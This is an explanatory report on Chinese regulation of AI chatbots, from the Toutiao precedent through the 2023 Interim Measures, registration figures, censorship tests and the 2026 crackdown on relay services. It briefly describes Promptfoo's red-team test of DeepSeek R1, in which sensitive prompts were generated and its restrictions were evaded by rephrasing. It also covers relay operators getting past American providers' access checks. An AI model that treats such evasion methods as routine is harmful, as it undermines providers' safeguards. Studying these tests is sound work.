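State media criticism in China sometimes comes before regulation. The clearest precedent is the campaign against Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, which used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) dates the dispute to December 2016, when ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not promote values. Later that month People's Daily, the party's flagship newspaper, argued that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and the last article called on the government to improve its regulations.

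The Beijing branch of the CAC then summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and two days later the app replaced its default social news feed with one promoting party narratives. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed in December 2021, five years after the first editorial. Sheehan thinks the party objected mainly because it had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had given that decision to an algorithm. ChatGPT made this problem worse because it also wrote the text.

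But China Daily's warning was a much weaker signal than the Toutiao campaign. In that campaign, People's Daily had repeatedly addressed Chinese readers and companies and said what it wanted them to change. The China Daily material quoted in Western coverage was in English and appeared on Twitter and YouTube, which the Great Firewall blocks, so its main audience was probably foreigners. It made no demand of Tencent or any other Chinese company.

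The two-day gap between the warning and the Nikkei report does not establish coordination either. Sheehan notes that state media coverage sometimes prepares for a decision and sometimes explains one already made. The date of the regulators' instruction is unknown, so it is unclear which applied here. ChatGPT was also one of the biggest subjects in the Chinese press that month, so a critical item was likely to appear close to any official action. The timing would look much the same whether an official requested the video as part of a plan or China Daily's reporters chose a popular topic themselves.

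### What it implied for Chinese chatbots

China Daily's argument about ChatGPT also applies to Chinese chatbots. If a chatbot's answers follow its training text, a Chinese company that trains on the global web will import the views China Daily complained about. Baidu was reportedly training Ernie Bot on global data, according to Freedom House. Using only domestic text would avoid some of that risk but reduce quality. Xiao Fang, the business reporter whose article Zhang translates, complained that Chinese platforms had closed off much of their content and filled the rest with material designed to kill time. The remaining option was to filter what users could ask and what the chatbot could answer.

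ChatYuan had already shown how hard this was. Yuan Yu, an AI company in Hangzhou, launched the chatbot, which ran as a mini program inside WeChat, on 3 February 2023. Its founder told reporters that it would "filter certain keywords" and go through more layers of review than an overseas product might. Some of the filters worked. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* describes a user who asked ChatYuan for its opinion of Xi and was told that the question contained forbidden terms.

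ChatYuan answered questions that contained no obvious keyword. Asked about the economy, it listed weak investment, a property bubble and pollution, among other problems, and concluded that the outlook was not optimistic. In a screenshot published by Taiwan News, it called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression, a description the Chinese government avoided. In another, though, it praised Xi as "a great leader". A keyword filter can detect a leader's name, but it cannot predict whether the answer to a harmless-looking question about growth will be too gloomy.

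The service then went offline. Taiwan News and Georgetown Security Studies Review say it had lasted three days. Global Voices says six, which is more convincing because it dates the suspension notice to 9 February. The notice cited a violation of regulations but did not identify the rule or the offending answer, and a later notice cited "system maintenance". Users assumed that the political answers were to blame. They were probably right, but the company declined to comment, and no regulator is known to have claimed responsibility. WeChat could also have acted on its own. Its owner, Tencent, had removed chatbots before, and ChinaFile mentions two that disappeared from a popular messaging app after giving unpatriotic answers about the South China Sea and the Communist Party.

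ChatYuan was suspended 11 days before China Daily's warning, so Chinese developers already knew that a chatbot's political answers could get it taken offline. They responded cautiously. In March, Freedom House (2023) noted that Wall Street Journal reporters had found several Chinese chatbots refusing to answer questions about Xi, and that people online had begun calling such services "ChatCCP". On Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, one user calculated that if OpenAI employed 500 people, a Chinese company with a comparable product would need 5,000 just to review the content.

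## Rules for Chinese chatbots and access to foreign ones from April 2023 to 2026

On 11 April 2023, seven weeks after the Nikkei report, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI for comment. Nikkei's sources had said that companies would have to report to regulators before launching a chatbot, and Article 6 of the draft proposed almost the same requirement. This makes that part of Nikkei's story more credible but does not help confirm the instruction to Tencent and Ant. A much revised version of the rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August.

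### From the draft to the Interim Measures

Between April and July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China softened most of the draft rules' demands on companies, but it also added an article on foreign services. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, for DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English text of the final rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

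| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public | Services to the mainland public; other research and use exempt |
| Political content | Output must "reflect" the core socialist values | Providers and users must "uphold" them |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
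| Assessment and registration | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could affect public opinion or mobilise people |
| After a prohibited answer | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report it; no deadline |
| Services from abroad | No article | CAC notifies other bodies to take "technical measures" |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover | No fines of its own |

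The core socialist values are twelve words that the party adopted in 2012, among them "patriotism", "harmony", "democracy" and "freedom". They are too general for a developer to test a chatbot against, so the list of prohibited content in the same clause is more useful. It includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The final version dropped the draft's ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order" and added a ban on content that harms the nation's image. Under either wording, an operator could still get into trouble if its chatbot described the Chinese economy as negatively as ChatYuan had.

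The accuracy requirement changed more. It had called for "true and accurate" output, which no developer could have guaranteed because language models sometimes invent facts. It became a duty to take effective measures, which a company can meet.

The exemption in Article 2 covers companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. In the English translation, the draft applied to research and development as such, but the Chinese is more ambiguous and could also mean development intended to serve the public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Balance and Development*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, welcomed the final wording, which they thought greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models and reassured those that wanted to use AI internally to improve efficiency. A Chinese company whose engineers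 write code with an American model is also exempt, because it is not offering a chatbot to the public. These rules do not require it to register anything, although laws on exporting data may still apply.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from 2018 rules that apply it to chat rooms, public accounts and mini programs, among other things, so it covers nearly any chatbot open to the public. The article does not mention a licence, but in practice companies wait for the CAC to finish reviewing their submissions before they launch.

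In February 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document describing what the assessment involves. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a random sample of 1,000. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that refused every political question would fail. Regulators evidently agreed with China Daily that training text shapes answers, because the document also covers that text. A company should not collect from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful.

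Under Article 20, if a service supplied from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC must notify "the relevant organs", which then take technical and other measures against it. The article does not specify the organs or the measures, but blocking by the Great Firewall is the obvious example. The firewall had already been blocking ChatGPT's website for more than five months when the article took effect, so the article cannot have been the original legal basis for the block. It did give the CAC an explicit basis for dealing with foreign services from then on.

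### Who signed

The CAC's official Chinese text of the final rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), lists seven issuing bodies: the CAC, the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. The list does not include the Central Propaganda Department.

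Two of the seven signatories were nevertheless deputy heads of the Propaganda Department. Zhuang Rongwen signed for the CAC and Cao Shumin for the broadcasting regulator.

The Interim Measures also give the department a formal role in supervising chatbots, under another name. Article 16 lists the authorities that supervise generative AI within their own fields, including press and publication. Since 2018 the Central Propaganda Department has run press and publication itself, using the title National Press and Publication Administration. Article 2 also allows separate rules on AI in news, publishing and film, all areas in which the department has authority. The measures date from July 2023, however, so they are not evidence of what the department did in February.

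### Ernie Bot and the growth of registration

Baidu's Ernie Bot was the first major test of how a Chinese chatbot would reach the public. Robin Li presented it on 16 March 2023 with recorded demonstrations, but Baidu gave access only to invited testers and business customers. It opened to the general public on 31 August, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. Several competitors, including Baichuan and SenseTime, opened their own chatbots the same day, so the timing probably depended mainly on when regulators finished reviewing the first group, though Baidu may also have needed some of that time to improve the product.

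Registration has since become routine. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 registered services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. The CAC's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 as of 31 October, so companies added more in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

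The CAC separately counts apps that call a model already on its national list. These apps go through a lighter procedure with the local internet regulator, and 955 had done so by the same date, up from 435 at the end of 2025. The app must display the model's name and its registration number. A small developer can now legally do roughly what the WeChat hobbyists did in December 2022, connecting a simple chat window to somebody else's model, as long as the model is on the CAC's list.

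Foreign companies can use this system if they accept its terms. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported in November 2026 that Apple Intelligence, the AI service on Apple's devices, had completed registration for tablets and laptops. Alibaba's chairman said in 2025 that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China, so a foreign brand's AI service did not necessarily use a foreign model.

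### What tests of Chinese models found

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and in English, to four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five foreign ones from the GPT and Llama families. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate.

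Differences in quality might explain some of the gap between Chinese and foreign models, since a weaker model gives worse answers about everything. But the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the subject mattered. Language did not explain the gap. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese training text can carry state influence into any company's model, but the refusals Pan and Xu measured seem to have a further cause. Rules that require a model to refuse certain questions are a likely one. Several of the models were old when the study appeared, so the percentages do not describe the chatbots on sale in late 2026.

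An earlier test produced a much higher figure. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a US company that makes tools for testing AI models, sent DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution. R1 refused about 85 percent of them, often with a statement in strongly nationalist language. Promptfoo had chosen prompts to provoke censorship and generated variations of them. This is a good way to find out what a model will not discuss, but the resulting figure is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal. The company also found the restrictions crude, because R1 often answered when a prompt left out China and asked about a similar case elsewhere.

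### How American companies closed their side

For a year and a half OpenAI did little to stop developers in China from using its API. In June 2024 it told them that from 9 July it would block API traffic from places where it did not support access. Chinese competitors immediately offered to help these customers switch to their models. Businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service in China, so the block mainly hurt small developers and resellers. This was OpenAI's decision, and no Chinese regulator is known to have asked for it.

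Anthropic went further in September 2025 by excluding majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they were based. It cited legal and security risks, including that the Chinese authorities could force such companies to hand over data. The rule was difficult to enforce. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes increased efforts at detection in July 2026, after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Chinese regulators had reportedly told Ant in 2023 not to offer an American chatbot to the public, while Anthropic was now trying to stop Ant from using one itself. A company in Ant's position could comply with the Chinese restriction while evading Anthropic's.

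### The 2026 action on relay services

Individual developers who wanted American models turned to relay services, which had become a large and disorderly business by 2026. China Newsweek's *Is This 'Effortless' Business Going Cold?* (2026) reports that operators of dubious relays register or buy accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and other foreign models in bulk to create an "account pool". A server outside China forwards customers' requests to those accounts and presents the service as a normal API. Free software handles billing and user management, and one operator estimated that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan was enough to start. Some sellers charged less than a tenth of the official price, which the same operator thought almost always meant the supply was illicit.

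On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security (2026), China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public about these services. State television carried the full notice as CCTV News's *Beware the Data Security Risks of 'AI Relay Stations'* (2026). The ministry acknowledged that relays were cheap and convenient, and that some let users get around restrictions on networks and on official authorisation to reach foreign models. It then described four dangers:

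- Operators keep what users type, and some sell it to other companies as training data.
- Some substitute a weaker model for the one the customer paid for.
- Some install malicious code that steals passwords or takes control of a computer.
- Some send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose personal information, trade secrets or even state secrets.

The ministry advised people to choose authorised platforms and to remove sensitive details before sending anything. It did not tell them to avoid foreign models, and it did not criticise those models' answers on politics. Its only objection to the content of answers was that substituted models produce poor ones.

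Independent tests found evidence of some of these dangers. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested more than 400 relays with her research group and told China Newsweek that nine had injected malicious code. Huxiu's *OpenAI Offers Justin Sun an Amnesty* (2026) cites an audit that ran tests to identify the models behind relays. In nearly 46 percent of those tests, the result did not match the advertised model.

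Chinese authorities gave no public reason for the reported instruction in 2023, but Nikkei's account and China Daily's warning both concerned what the chatbot told its users. By 2026 the stated concern was about what Chinese users were sending out. The customers had also changed, and *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) describes developers looking for better coding ability. Requests for help with debugging are less likely to produce politically unwelcome answers, such as opinions about Xinjiang. The public, meanwhile, had hundreds of registered chatbots to choose from.

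The notice is not evidence that officials had stopped caring about political content, because protecting secrets is the security ministry's job and it would probably have written about data in 2023 too. The CAC was also running a campaign against misuse of AI. According to Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest from a Chinese law firm, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The digest does not specify how many of the products were relays.

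Police had begun to act before the ministry's warning. In May 2026 a Shanghai relay operator known online as "Guapi" said he was closing his service. He wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining API models, and that he was on bail and expected to be convicted. His account is the only source for most of these details. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that bypassing a foreign platform's login and location checks could amount to intruding into a computer system under Chinese law. OpenAI and Anthropic use such checks to keep Chinese customers out, so on his reading people could be prosecuted in China for bypassing them.

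The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, reported that more relays closed in August after police questioned operators in Hangzhou. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the questioning in Hangzhou. There is better evidence of a wider crackdown. TMTPost's *The Life and Death of AI Relay Stations* (2026), a contributed article on a Chinese technology site, described tougher action by police and internet regulators that year, with sites seized and operators fleeing or applying for licences. People in the trade guessed that 60 to 70 percent of the relays that could be found online had disappeared within three months of May. There is no official count, and closed sites often return under a new address.

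The business survived anyway. In September, *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reported that relays were still hiding the identity of users in China from American companies. In early October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described rapid growth in the resale of Claude. *China's Token Grey Market*, a column by An Gwang-seop (2026), cites a report from the US technology publication The Information about an ordinary office building in Haidian, Beijing's university district, where six of the roughly 30 tenants were selling access to American models. These sellers were renting offices in the capital, so they do not seem to have expected imminent police action, which suggests that enforcement was uneven or aimed at particular methods.

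OpenAI then required any service that passes on direct access to its models, wherever it is based, to obtain its approval first, starting on 20 November 2026. Companies that only build a model into their own app are exempt. According to Huxiu, approved services must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected violations and help to enforce bans, so that a user banned from one relay cannot move to another. Huxiu thought these rules would be especially awkward for b.ai, a relay founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, because it lets customers log in and pay anonymously.
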